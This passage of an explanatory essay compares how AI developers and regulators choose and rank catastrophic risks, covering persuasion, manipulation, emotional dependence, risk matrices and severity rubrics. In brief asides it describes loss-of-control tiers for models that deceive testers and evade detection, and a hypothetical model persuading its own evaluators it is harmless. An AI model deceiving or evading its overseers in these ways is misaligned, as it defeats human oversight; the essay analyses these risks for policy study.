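| Instantaneous or irremediable | Passes as irremediable | Depends on whether a later vote could undo the damage | Probably fails; the harm is slow and many people could recover |

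Even the pathogen, the most feared item on every developer's list, isn't instantaneous. A virus would take weeks or months to spread. It still passes the test because there would be few ways to stop it.

The result for persuasion depends heavily on which outcome the assessor names, even for the same campaign using the same model. If the outcome is that many voters have changed their minds, the harm is gradual and another campaign might change them back. If the outcome is that the winning party cancels the next election, people feel the effects at once and may have no peaceful way to reverse them.

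Emotional dependence has the weakest case, mainly because it is hard to measure before release. OpenAI wants to test a model's capabilities at that stage, but dependence also involves the user's circumstances, how the product remembers past conversations, and how often it prompts the user to return. The harm could be severe enough to qualify. If 500 million people used a chatbot and dependence on it caused one extra suicide a year for every 100,000 users, 5,000 people would die each year, enough to meet OpenAI's severity floor. That rate is invented, and the true figure could be zero, or negative if chatbots talk some people out of suicide.

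OpenAI has applied its own tests generously to another category, AI self-improvement. It tracks this category because a rapid, hard-to-track acceleration in AI capabilities could have "hard-to-predict severely harmful consequences". It may well be right to do so, as losing control of AI could be worse than any of the three cases above. But OpenAI doesn't identify a particular disaster or estimate a death toll in that justification. If a category can pass with unpredictable consequences, it is hard to see why persuasion would fail for lack of a specific disaster.

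### Persuasion as a tracked risk

In the first version of its framework, OpenAI (2023) tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, CBRN threats and model autonomy, meaning a model's ability to act and survive without human help. It chose these categories as a minimal set of "tripwires" for any catastrophe it could reasonably envision.

Its concern about persuasion was largely about cost. Strong persuasion is rare because it takes a lot of human effort, such as a face-to-face conversation or a highly polished podcast. A model could produce anything up to its own level of skill for almost nothing. OpenAI set four risk levels by comparing models with human persuaders:

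| Level | The model is about as persuasive as | Why OpenAI drew the line there |
|---|---|---|
| Low | A low-quality article | Such articles are already common and have little effect |
| Medium | A typical opinion piece, or a conversation with a random person | It would be like hiring a large, cheap and moderately skilled workforce |
| High | A "country-wide change agent" | It could dramatically affect elections |
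| Critical | Nobody; it could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest | It would be a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states |

If a model still scored High after OpenAI had added safeguards, the company could not release it, and if it still scored Critical, the company could not develop it further. OpenAI would therefore have had to delay releasing a model that could swing a national election, even if the model was harmless in a laboratory.

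OpenAI admitted that the levels in all four categories were speculative, and the higher persuasion levels would have been difficult to apply. Researchers can compare a person's article with a model's by asking readers for their opinions before and after reading each one. It's much less clear how they would compare a model with somebody who can change a whole country. There are few such people, they have mostly succeeded in unusual circumstances, and researchers can't repeat those events with a different speaker.

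### What OpenAI did in April 2025

When OpenAI removed persuasion from the second version of its framework, it didn't say which of the five tests persuasion had failed.

OpenAI's framework includes Research Categories for capabilities that don't meet all five tests but could still cause or contribute to severe harm. If persuasion had failed the tests only because it was hard to measure or slow to do damage, OpenAI could have put it there with nuclear weapons. Instead, it left persuasion out of both lists. Either the company no longer thought persuasion could contribute to severe harm, or it did but chose not to study the risk under this framework. The first explanation is hard to reconcile with what OpenAI wrote in 2023 about controlling nation-states, and the company hasn't given a reason that would support the second.

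OpenAI kept parts of the old category under other names. In 2023, it included tests of deception and social engineering (tricking people into giving up information or access) under persuasion. It now mentions social engineering under Long-range Autonomy and deception under Undermining Safeguards, both of them Research Categories. The framework therefore still covers a model that talks an employee into revealing a password, but it does not cover mass political persuasion, such as convincing a country to abandon its courts.

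OpenAI left everything else to its ordinary rules and product monitoring. It restricts the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and it investigates covert influence operations. Its Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave, forbids using them to manipulate political views. The company also said it would continue to study its models' "persuasive and relational capabilities", including their effects on emotional well-being. This research is the part of the framework closest to the widow's problem, but no release depends on the results.

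OpenAI argued that many of the challenges of AI persuasion need solutions "at a systemic or societal level". As examples of its own contribution, it mentioned its work with C2PA, a group that develops a standard for recording where images and videos come from, and its support for legislation on the same subject in Florida and California. Such records could help a viewer spot a fake video of a candidate, but they would not help a voter who knows she is talking to a chatbot and finds it convincing.

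The need for help from society also doesn't set persuasion apart from the risks that OpenAI kept. If a model reached the Critical threshold for biology, the company would contribute to public policy and pandemic preparedness, but it would also halt further development until it had worked out adequate safeguards. It evidently doesn't see public measures as a substitute for its own safeguards in that case.

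### Critics and a defence

The next day, Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported the reaction in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, an article for Fortune. Oren Etzioni, who formerly led the Allen Institute for AI and founded a group that fights AI-manipulated content, called the change a mistake because models were becoming more persuasive. Courtney Radsch, a senior fellow at Brookings and other institutions, objected that persuasion could be "existentially dangerous" to some individuals, such as children, and to people in authoritarian states. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried more generally that companies were downgrading risks just as their models seemed to be getting closer to posing them.

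Radsch's objection is more to the framework's design than to how OpenAI applied it. If a chatbot talks a child into hurting himself, the child has suffered the worst harm possible for him, but one death is far below the severity floor. Someone who accepts the floor would want to know whether thousands of children are in danger. Etzioni's objection is harder to answer on OpenAI's own terms, since a preparedness policy should track growing ability.

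The best defence came from an AI safety researcher outside OpenAI, who spoke to Goldman and Kahn anonymously. The researcher thought terms of service were a reasonable way to deal with malicious persuasion, because such persuasion is difficult to evaluate before release and more "amorphous and ambivalent" than help with a weapon or a cyberattack.

Both points have force. An expert can mark a model's advice about growing a virus as right or wrong, but whether an argument persuades depends on who reads it and what they already believed, and the effect may fade within days. Persuasion also does a great deal of good. Goldman and Kahn mention research from Cornell and MIT in which talking with chatbots led people to question conspiracy theories. A developer can train a model to refuse questions about anthrax and lose little of value, but a model that couldn't change anyone's mind would be a poor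 tutor and no help to a smoker trying to quit.

Monitoring also works better against persuasion than against weapons. A political influence campaign has to reach many people, usually over weeks, so a company that watches for patterns of misuse has a chance to close the accounts before polling day. Closing an account achieves very little after somebody has obtained a working recipe for a pathogen.

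These are good arguments against the 2023 thresholds, and perhaps against any rule that would automatically hold back a persuasive model, but they don't justify leaving persuasion off the research list. For a Research Category, OpenAI promises only to develop its account of the threat, work on better tests and share summaries of its findings where feasible. One of the main reasons it gives for having such a list is that some risks are hard to measure.

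Society may also not always be able to repair the harm from persuasion later, because repair depends on people who notice the damage and want to fix it, and successful persuasion reduces their number. If a model could convince almost anyone to act against their own interest, it could presumably convince the journalists and officials who ought to raise the alarm. It might even convince the staff testing it that it was harmless. Such a model may never exist, but OpenAI seems to have written the irremediable half of its final test with problems like this in mind.

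### Google's manipulation level

Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework on 22 September 2025. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced a Critical Capability Level for it, based on the company's earlier research into how generative AI manipulates people. A model reaches this level if somebody could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in certain high-stakes contexts, in a way that could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm.

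Google allows for the change to happen "over the course of interactions with the model", so a campaign that wears down its targets over months could count. This leaves more room for gradual harm than OpenAI's tests do. But Google classes manipulation as misuse, which it defines as a threat actor using a model to cause harm, so the level still leaves out the young man whose chatbot shapes his opinions without anyone intending it.

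The manipulation level can affect a release, because Google would require the same process, including a safety case, for a model that reached it as for one that reached the critical level for weapons. But in version 3.1 of the framework, Google still calls the level exploratory and warns that it may change substantially.

Google also argues against very expensive security for such a model. Security here means protecting the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, because a thief who copied them could strip out the safeguards. Google argues that the harm would develop at a "lower velocity" than some others and that social defences against large-scale misuse are viable. It sees both as reasons against measures that would substantially hinder innovation.

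The practical effect is smaller than one would expect from the argument. Google recommends the same security level, 2+, for manipulation as for CBRN weapons and cyberattacks. This level includes protection against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. Google recommends higher levels, 3 and 4, only for its automated AI research thresholds.

Google and OpenAI agree that manipulation acts more slowly than a weapon and that society has some defences against it. Google lists the danger first, then uses speed to decide how much protection it needs. OpenAI makes speed one of its criteria for listing a danger, although a slow harm can still qualify if it is irremediable. Google's approach suits gradual harm better, because an assessor who misjudges the speed has only chosen the wrong level of protection and still has a test that might reveal the error.

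Google doesn't say what the social defences are. They presumably include reporters, election officials, teachers and rival campaigns, and they are much weaker in some places than in others. A town that has lost its newspaper has fewer of them, and the authoritarian states Radsch discusses have fewer still. An argument that relies on these defences would be stronger if Google checked how strong they are.

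### The EU Code of Practice

European law has since given OpenAI a reason to look at manipulation again. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, broadly, risks that could affect society as a whole. In July 2025, the European Commission published a Code of Practice explaining how developers can do this.

Companies that sign the Code's safety chapter must always assess four specified risks: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code's examples include risks to public mental health, risks to democratic processes and risks from the concentration of power. A company must consider this wider list, but beyond the four specified risks it has to assess only those it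 decides are systemic risks from its model.

The balance between the two lists was contentious while officials were drafting the Code. Goldman and Kahn report that some members of the European Parliament objected to a draft in April 2025, complaining that it had made testing models for disinformation and damage to democracy voluntary instead of required. The final text requires developers to assess the risk of manipulation, but it leaves falsehoods that a model spreads without any strategy on the wider list.

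The Code is more flexible about speed than OpenAI's framework. Rapid onset and difficulty of reversal can contribute to a risk being systemic, but neither is essential, so a slow and partly reversible harm could qualify. On paper, the Code could therefore cover emotional dependence as a risk to public mental health, a basis for inclusion that OpenAI's framework lacks.

Signing the Code is voluntary, but complying with the Act is mandatory. The Act's duties took effect in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them, including with fines, since August 2026. Meta declined to sign the Code when it came out, so it has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

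### A category without tiers

The four categories in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework match the Code's four specified risks. OpenAI defines one of them, harmful manipulation, as the "strategic distortion of human behavior", including influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns to manipulate public opinion. OpenAI was therefore listing a risk very similar to persuasion again, thirteen months after dropping it.

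For cyber offence, CBRN weapons and loss of control, OpenAI estimates the likelihood and severity of harm and sets three tiers of capability, with examples. It has no tiers for manipulation, though. It says it is in the early stages of working out how to assess the risk and that its approach "remains exploratory". It also thinks monitoring after release may deal with such risks better than testing models beforehand.

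The lack of tiers matters because OpenAI reviews each category's tiers when it decides whether to accept the risk that remains after safeguards. Staff can check whether a model's cyber capability has moved from tier 2 to tier 3, but manipulation has no tiers, so no score on a persuasion test would move a model into a more dangerous one. The company could still refuse to release a model that it judged too manipulative, but it would have to devise a standard at the time.

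Uncertainty alone doesn't explain the difference. OpenAI also calls most of its loss-of-control tiers exploratory and says they may evolve substantially, yet it published three of them. They describe a model that can deceive people in narrow tests, one that reliably evades detection, and one for which monitoring can't reliably rule out evasion. The company could have written equally provisional tiers for manipulation, starting from its four-level scale from 2023.

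OpenAI has a reasonable point that monitoring can reveal things that a test before release can't. An influence operation involves real accounts, real targets and a political setting that nobody can fully reproduce in a laboratory. But monitoring still needs a standard for how much manipulation would justify restricting a model that hundreds of millions of people already use, and that standard is harder to set after launch.

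OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is supposed to include practices that go beyond the law, but its legal document is broader on manipulation. Neither document has a manipulation threshold that could interrupt work on a model, as the cyber threshold did with Astra.

### How well developers justify what they leave out

OpenAI did not explain which test persuasion failed. This is typical of the industry, though OpenAI explains itself better than its competitors. Stelling and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI scored twelve frameworks on whether companies "clearly justified and documented" the risks they excluded. A company could earn a high score by covering all the main risks in the literature, or by supporting its omissions with research, its own published analysis, or a review by named outside experts.

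| Score for justifying exclusions | Developers |
|---|---|
| 50% | OpenAI |
| 25% | Anthropic, G42 |
| 10% | Meta, Google DeepMind, NVIDIA, Cohere |
| 0% | Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, Magic, Naver |

On SaferAI's scale, 10% means a company barely acknowledges the subject and 50% means it covers the subject moderately well, with important gaps. Stelling and colleagues credit OpenAI and Meta with publishing criteria for inclusion, but note that neither company explains why the categories it excluded fail those criteria.

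Cohere did explain why it omitted nuclear and radiological risks and AI that acts or replicates on its own. It argued that studies of these dangers had immature methods and often lacked a clear account of how the harm would occur. This reasoning is close to OpenAI's measurability test, but Cohere used it to exclude AI autonomy, while OpenAI investigates the same danger as a Research Category.

A low score for explanations doesn't necessarily mean a narrow list of risks. Google DeepMind received only 10% for its explanations but 75% for its coverage of known risks, partly because its framework includes manipulation. The scores also have limits, since they involve judgement and measure what companies write rather than what they do, and SaferAI helped G42 write its framework. Some companies have since changed their documents, including Anthropic, whose version 2.2 SaferAI assessed.

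The more serious limitation for gradual harm is that SaferAI's own list of the main risks from chatbots includes only cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, manipulation and loss of control, including automated AI research. A company that covered these and broke loss of control into its parts would satisfy the criterion for justified exclusions without mentioning emotional dependence.

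## Putting unlike harms on one scale

OpenAI's five tests separate harms that can hold up a release from harms that can't, but they don't rank the harms within either group. A company still needs a common scale to decide whether its next ten researchers should work on pathogens or emotional dependence, and anyone who surveys experts about AI needs one to combine answers about pandemics, fraud and rigged elections. The commonly used scales give odd results when one harm is rare and enormous and the other is common and small, as is roughly the case with a pandemic and overreliance.

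### Expected harm and the risk matrix

*Expected harm* is a harm's likelihood multiplied by its severity, the calculation that put the gas boiler ahead of the stair carpet. Few organisations have good enough figures for this, so many use a *risk matrix* instead. It is a grid with bands of likelihood along one side and bands of severity along the other, and each cell has a rating such as low, medium or high. A manager who can't say whether a flood has a 3% or a 6% chance can still call it "unlikely". The World Health Organization uses matrices for public health emergencies and for drinking water, as Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015) note in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*

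A risk matrix can rank a smaller hazard above a larger one. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, found mathematically that a typical matrix may correctly compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, retells one of Cox's examples, in which two fuel leaks are rated under a US military standard. The first leak loses an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and the second loses 10 pounds once a week. Both fall in the top frequency band, but an ounce counts as negligible and 10 pounds as at least marginal, so the first leak is rated a medium risk and the second a high one. Yet the first leak loses 1 × 5 × 24 × 7 = 840 ounces a week, or 52.5 pounds, which is more than five times as much as the second.

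The ranking goes wrong because the assessor rates the severity of a single leak, and the top frequency band has no upper limit. Gradual harm, like the hourly leak, adds up from many small events. An evening when the widow stays in with her chatbot would rate as negligible, and 300 such evenings a year would rank much the same as 30.

The errors are worst when the severe hazards are also the rare ones. In a simplified version of Cox's argument, an assessor scores frequency and severity from 0 to 1 and calls any score above 0.5 high. A hazard that is high on one scale is rated medium, and a hazard that is high on neither is rated low. Suppose each hazard's two scores add up to 0.75, so that the more severe ones happen less often. A hazard with a severity of 0.6 and a frequency of 0.15 is then rated medium, with an expected harm of 0.09, while one with a severity of 0.4 and a frequency of 0.35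 is rated low, with an expected harm of 0.14. Every medium hazard in this set has a smaller expected harm than every low one, so tossing a coin to pick the larger risk would work better than trusting the matrix. Cox calls matrices "worse than useless" for such cases.

Matrices may have less trouble ranking real hazards than Cox's argument suggests. Vatanpour and colleagues tested a matrix on 12 infections that can pass through donated blood, using Canadian data from 1987 to 1996. The more serious infections were much rarer, as Cox's argument requires, but the matrix still ranked the medium risks above the low ones correctly. They found reversals only after adding data points generated from the trend in the real ones. The matrix did hide large differences, with expected harm varying by a factor of 1,000 within the low category alone. They concluded that a matrix should inform decisions but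 not drive them.

Better-drawn cells would reduce the errors but not eliminate them. A rarer hazard has to be more severe to have the same expected harm as a more common one, so hazards with equal expected harm lie along a curve, while the cells of a matrix have straight edges. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains why some cells must therefore contain hazards that belong in another category. Many designers also make avoidable errors. An article in JPT, a magazine for petroleum engineers, describes published matrices in which some red (unacceptable) cells carried less risk than some yellow ones.

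Krisper would replace matrices with numerical ranges and probability distributions. This is good advice for fuel leaks, which engineers can count, but there is no record of past AI-designed pandemics from which to calculate a rate. An estimate of "0.3% a year" for such a pandemic would be as much a personal judgement as "unlikely". However, a colleague who thinks the chance is 3% could see from the number that the two estimates differ by a factor of ten, whereas both people might have accepted "unlikely".

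### A million deaths, $100 billion or the end of democracy

To compare a death with a stolen election, someone has to decide how many deaths are as bad as a stolen election. A *severity rubric* is a table that records such decisions by defining levels of harm for several kinds of harm. Saeri and colleagues used one with ten kinds of harm and five levels when they asked experts to rate 24 risks from AI.

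The kinds of harm come from *Adding structure to AI Harm*, a framework from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes a scale built on CSET's work, with measurable criteria for each level. A language model uses the scale to rate news reports of AI incidents. MIT FutureTech, which ran the survey of experts, has published the version of the scale the experts saw. A "negligible" level, below the four shown here, covers harms such as minor injuries and losses under $10,000.

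| Kind of harm | Minor (2) | Substantial (3) | Severe (4) | Catastrophic (5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | Injuries but no deaths | 1–99 casualties | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | More than 1 million deaths |
| Infrastructure | Local disruption | Regional disruption or loss of a critical service | Regional or national collapse | Continental or global collapse |
| Property damage; financial loss (same figures for both) | $10,000–$1 million | $1 million–$100 million | $100 million–$10 billion | $100 billion or more |
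| Environment | Damage that is at least partly reversible | Long-term or ecosystem-wide damage | Collapsed ecosystems or permanent loss of habitat | Devastation of a continent or the planet |
| Toxic or malicious content | Very offensive content, or misinformation affecting thousands | Harassment, or incitement affecting thousands | Large coordinated attacks or mass radicalisation | Breakdown of society, or of truth and trust worldwide |
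| Differential treatment | Clear or systemic discrimination | Widespread or institutional discrimination | Oppression, up to conditions like apartheid | Oppression on a global scale |
| Human and civil rights | Serious restrictions on thousands | Violations affecting thousands | Suppression of the rights of hundreds of thousands to millions | Complete abolition of rights |
| Democratic norms | Election interference | Systematic voter suppression | Authoritarian takeover | Global collapse of democracy, or permanent authoritarian rule |
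| Privacy | Breach affecting up to 1,000 people | Up to 1 million people | More than 1 million people | Total surveillance |

Some harms fall between the levels. A loss of $50 billion is too large to count as severe and too small to count as catastrophic. Saeri and colleagues explain that this gap opened when they raised the minimum for a catastrophic financial loss from $10 billion to $100 billion after a pilot because some risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year. The rights column has a similar gap between "thousands" of people and "hundreds of thousands", so a crackdown on 50,000 people doesn't clearly fit any level.

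Each level also covers a very wide range of harm. An accident that kills 100 people and a war that kills 900,000 are both rated severe. Discrimination, one of the columns defined in words, is hard to grade because "systemic" discrimination is minor while "systemic" oppression is severe, and an assessor has to decide where one becomes the other.

Mylius writes that the scale measures severity within each kind of harm and that he does "not assert equivalence between harm levels across categories". Few people would accept the comparisons that come from reading it that way. The scale rates interference in a national election as minor, the same level as a $10,000 loss, and an authoritarian takeover as severe, the same level as a fraud that costs a bank $100 million.

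The survey still depended on that equivalence. When a risk could cause several kinds of harm, experts had to use the highest level that applied, which meant comparing columns. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty and suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might belong nearer to 100 million deaths than to the one million it is now paired with. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) uses a different equivalence, pairing severe disruption of the global order with several million deaths.

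The highest-level rule underrates harms that spread across many columns. If dependence on chatbots did substantial damage to health, finances, privacy and democratic norms, it would get a 3, the same as a risk that did substantial damage only to property. The rule does not lower the rating of a weapon that causes one kind of terrible harm.

The rubric's columns that use words instead of numbers are probably less reliable too. Mylius's early spot-checks suggested that the language model's rating differed from a person's by one or two levels in about 20% of incidents, and the disagreements were more common in those columns. The reason, which CSET had already given, is that people can observe tangible harms, such as injuries and lost money, so data on them is more consistent than data on intangible harms.

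None of the ten columns covers a person's autonomy or relationships, and shared knowledge appears mainly at the catastrophic level, as a global breakdown of truth and trust. The lower levels of the same column describe offensive posts, harassment and radicalisation, so they don't cover smaller losses of shared knowledge, such as a town losing its newspaper. The version now in use for MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* has columns for psychological and epistemic harm, but it still rates one incident at a time. MIT notes that it misses diffuse harms that build up across many events, such as job losses.

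### What each floor implies about the price of a life

A rule that treats 50 deaths and $1 billion as equally serious implies a rate of $20 million per death. The same division gives very different rates for other rules:

| Where deaths and dollars are paired | Deaths | Dollars | Implied dollars per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity rubric, lowest catastrophic harm | 1 million | $100 billion | $100,000 |
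| Severity rubric, lowest severe harm | 100 | $100 million | $1 million |
| RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | 100 | $1 billion | $10 million |
| SB 53 | 50 | $1 billion | $20 million |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, read as 2,000 deaths and $200 billion | 2,000 | $200 billion | $100 million |

OpenAI's rate depends on how one reads "thousands" and "hundreds of billions". It would be about $22 million per death for 9,000 deaths and $200 billion, but $450 million for 2,000 deaths and $900 billion. The rubric's rate drops from $1 million per death at the severe floor to $100,000 at the catastrophic floor, because the death toll rises 10,000-fold and the money only 1,000-fold. Before Saeri and colleagues raised the financial floor, the rate at the top would have been $10,000.

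US agencies use an official dollar value for preventing one death when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. The Department of Transportation's figure was $13.2 million in 2023 prices. Economists call this the *value of a statistical life*, and they derive it from what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of dying. If 100,000 people would each pay $132 to lower their chance of dying by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay $13.2 million to prevent one death on average.

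California's rate is about one and a half times the official one, which is close given how rough both are. OpenAI's is more than seven times higher than the official rate, and the rubric's catastrophic rate is about 130 times lower. A high rate makes a purely financial harm less likely to count. At the official value, a $150 billion loss is as bad as about 11,000 deaths, yet it falls below OpenAI's floor as read here, while 2,000 deaths meet it. The rubric's low rate has the opposite effect. Under the rubric, a $100 billion loss is catastrophic but 500,000 deaths are only severe, even though those deaths are worth $6.6 trillion at the official value. So when an expert using the rubric gives a risk a 15% chance of catastrophe, a reader can't assume the expert had a million deaths in mind.

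The drafters may not have intended any such rate. They could have picked 50 deaths and $1 billion separately, as round numbers that each mark an unusually bad event. SB 53 supports this reading because it doesn't add the two kinds of harm together, as a real rate would allow. An attack that killed 40 people and destroyed $900 million of property would fall outside the law, even though it would reach 80% of the floor for deaths and 90% of the floor for damage. An attack that killed 51 people and damaged nothing would fall within it.

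The rates are still useful because they show that the value of lives relative to money differs between these documents. They also show which harms are given no monetary value, such as a lost friendship or a weaker habit of independent thought.

### What an average level hides

The levels of a rubric form an *ordinal* scale, meaning the numbers give the order of the levels but not the distances between them. Places in a race are ordinal, since the runner-up may have finished one second or one hour after the winner. Krisper points out that arithmetic on such numbers has no defined meaning, although people who would never multiply "high" by "moderate" will readily multiply 3 by 2.

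Suppose one risk is certain to cause a level 3 harm, and another is equally likely to cause a level 1 or level 5 harm. Both have a mean level of 3. A level 3 harm kills at most 99 people. The second risk has a 50% chance of killing more than a million, so its expected death toll is over 500,000, at least 5,000 times as many.

The average hides this because each step up in level adds one point to the score, however much harm it adds. In the money columns, most levels are about 100 times the size of the one below, so moving from level 4 to 5 adds far more harm than moving from 2 to 3. Averaging levels therefore gives too little weight to the largest outcomes, the ones safety frameworks exist to prevent.

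The survey results show this effect. For each risk they knew about, each expert divided 100 points among the five levels according to how likely they thought each level was over five years.

| Risk | Mean severity, 1 to 5 | Chance of catastrophe | 95% interval for that chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

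The two risks have almost the same mean severity, 3.49 and 3.44, but the chance of catastrophe is about 64% higher for weapons and cyberattacks, a gap of 8.2 percentage points. If every catastrophe killed exactly a million people, that gap would amount to 82,000 more expected deaths, a difference not apparent from the mean scores.

The near-tie also obscures a small difference in the other direction. When the mean is recalculated without the catastrophic outcomes, it is about 3.2 for false information and about 3.1 for weapons. The experts apparently thought false information would do slightly more damage in cases short of catastrophe. A company therefore has reason to put weapons first if it cares most about the worst case, and a weak reason to put false information first if it cares about the likely case. The intervals for catastrophe overlap, so neither order is secure.

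Saeri and colleagues published the chances of catastrophe alongside the averages, which is the right remedy. Even so, a catastrophe from false information would more likely be a collapse of trust than a million deaths, and the two outcomes share a level only because the rubric assigns them the same one. The expected deaths above therefore illustrate how averages work and don't estimate how many people either risk would kill.

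### Judging severity without adding it up

Companies have had another way to rank unlike harms since 2011, when the UN Human Rights Council endorsed the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. Under the principles, a company judges the severity of a harm by its *scale*, meaning how grave it is for those affected; its *scope*, meaning how many people it affects; and its *remediability*, meaning how far a remedy could restore them to a position as good as before. Any one of these can make a harm severe. Likelihood matters less than severity, and a company shouldn't delay addressing a grave harm just because it is improbable.

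The UN test doesn't require a harm to be sudden. Under the principles, a company that can't address every harm at once should start with the most severe ones and those that delay would make irremediable. A slow harm that people can still repair would fail OpenAI's final test, but under the UN approach it may move up the order of priority because the chance to repair it is running out. For example, a developer that noticed the first local newspapers closing would have grounds to act while there were still reporters to rehire.

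The weakness of the UN test is that it has no rule for weighing one feature against another. Two careful assessors could both follow the test and still disagree about whether the death of one child is more severe than the humiliation of 100,000 people. A rubric at least requires its writers to record an answer that others can challenge.

In *AI Harmonics*, Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025) try to rank harms using past incidents. They argue that numerical severity scores are often arbitrary, and cite work in which curators of the AI Incident Database rated the same incident differently. They use AIAAIC, a public collection of incidents and controversies involving AI, whose entries people have labelled by type of harm. They order the harms by severity without assuming how far apart the levels are, then measure how concentrated each category's harms are in a few neighbouring levels, as opposed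 to being spread evenly along the scale. Their measure adapts the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality.

Political and physical harms were the most concentrated, and Vei and colleagues conclude that both need urgent attention. The order of the categories stayed stable when they varied the number of labels and introduced errors into the labels. Most safety frameworks leave out political harm, one of the two categories at the top of this ranking.

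Two problems limit how far the index can be relied on. It uses recorded incidents, so it gives no score to a harm that has never occurred, such as an engineered pandemic, or to one that nobody reports as an incident, such as the slow decline of a person's judgement. It also has much the same problem with averages as the survey's means. Vei and colleagues explain that, on purely ranked data, their index is a linear transformation of the Criticality Index, an older measure of cyber risk that averages ranks. A category with a few disasters among many trivial incidents could therefore score the same as a category of uniformly moderate ones.

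### Three harms in different orders

The pathogen, political campaign and companion chatbot used to illustrate OpenAI's five tests can also show, with invented figures, how much a ranking of harms depends on the method. Suppose a new pathogen has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of killing 2 million people. A persuasion campaign has a 1 in 20 chance each year of ending free elections in a country of 50 million, without killing anyone directly. Dependence on chatbots is certain to cause 5,000 suicides a year and also leads several million people to lose some of their friends.

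The matrix in this comparison multiplies the rubric's level by 1 if the chance of harm is below 1 in 100, by 2 if it is from 1 in 100 to 1 in 2, and by 3 if it is higher.

| Method | Resulting order |
|---|---|
| Expected deaths a year | Dependence (5,000), pathogen (2,000), persuasion (0) |
| Rubric, with a year's harm added up | Pathogen (level 5), then persuasion and dependence together (level 4) |
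| Rubric, one incident at a time | Pathogen (5), persuasion (4), dependence (3) |
| Risk matrix | Dependence (4 × 3 = 12), persuasion (4 × 2 = 8), pathogen (5 × 1 = 5) |
| UN Guiding Principles | Probably pathogen, persuasion, dependence |
| AI Harmonics | Political harm and physical harm near the top, which would cover persuasion and the suicides; pathogen unranked |

Given the same facts, two methods rank dependence first and two others rank it last. Dependence drops a level on the rubric when an assessor treats each suicide as a separate incident, much as California's law did not cover the nerve gas poisonings because they were 600 separate incidents. The matrix ranks the pathogen last because it compresses the scales for both severity and likelihood. It scores 2 million deaths only a quarter higher than 5,000, and a certainty only three times as high as a 1 in 1,000 chance.

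The UN order is the most debatable. The pathogen is grave, widespread and irremediable. The end of free elections affects 50 million people and might take decades to reverse. Dependence is as grave as the pathogen for the 5,000 who die, but most of the people it affects could recover, so it probably comes third. An assessor who treated the suicides as a separate harm could reasonably put them second.

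The order produced by expected deaths depends on two inputs that nobody knows, even though the method looks like the most rigorous one. The first is the pathogen's annual chance. If it were above 1 in 400 instead of 1 in 1,000, the pathogen would rank above dependence. The second is how bad it is for a country to lose its elections, which the method sets at zero. If that loss were as bad as 40,000 deaths, persuasion would tie with the pathogen, because one-twentieth of 40,000 is 2,000. At 100,000 deaths it would tie with dependence, and above that it would rank first. For a country of 50 million, 100,000 deaths is one person in 500. People have fought wars over self-government in which a larger share of the population died, so a figure above 100,000 isn't absurd, but a risk team couldn't look it up.

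### How test results relate to severity

Safety frameworks mostly avoid putting unlike harms on one scale by setting a separate threshold for each danger. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), a memo from the University of Oxford's AI governance initiative, compares the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international standards for risk management. Under those standards, an organisation uses its analysis to assess how likely and how severe a harm is, a step the frameworks generally leave implicit.

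Suppose a model raises the share of novices who can complete a difficult laboratory task from 10% to 40%. That result is clear, but it doesn't show how many of those novices would want to make a weapon, how many would succeed at the remaining steps, or how many people they would kill. A company needs at least rough estimates of these numbers before it can say how much risk it is accepting. Ziosi and colleagues could judge only what the companies had published, so the companies may well have such estimates internally.

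Aviation has an explicit link between acceptable risk and engineering requirements. Regulators require that a catastrophic failure occur less than once in a billion flight hours, which is about 114,000 years of continuous flying. Engineers can use that limit to calculate how reliable a particular valve must be. The limit applies to every cause of a crash, so valves and software have to meet the same standard.

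In their memo, Ziosi and colleagues found it unclear whether tiers in the AI frameworks are comparable across domains. OpenAI uses the labels High and Critical for both biology and cybersecurity, but a model rated High in biology might pose ten times the risk of one rated High in cybersecurity, or a tenth. Anthropic, Google and Meta have rewritten their frameworks since the memo, and OpenAI's document of May 2026 gives estimates of likelihood and severity for cyber offence, CBRN weapons and loss of control.

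One defence of leaving the link loose is that the chance that a stranger will misuse a model is far harder to estimate than the failure rate of a valve. A company that had to agree on the figure before acting might argue about it until after the launch. A capability threshold lets staff act on something they can observe, as OpenAI did with Astra.

But the loose link makes it harder to argue for adding a harm to the list. If OpenAI published the level of risk that its High threshold for cybersecurity represents, a researcher studying dependence could try to show that dependence on a chatbot poses a greater risk. Without that figure, the researcher can show that dependence is harmful, but not that it is worse than something the company already treats as a reason to delay a release.

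## Whose judgement sets the order

Deciding how many deaths are as bad as a lost election takes a value judgement, so a ranking that includes both depends on whom a developer asks. Under the safety frameworks, company staff choose which catastrophic risks to cover, with advice from specialists and governments, and executives make the final decisions. Users and the wider public have almost no formal role, though many of them worry about harms that the frameworks leave out.

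### Who advises and who decides
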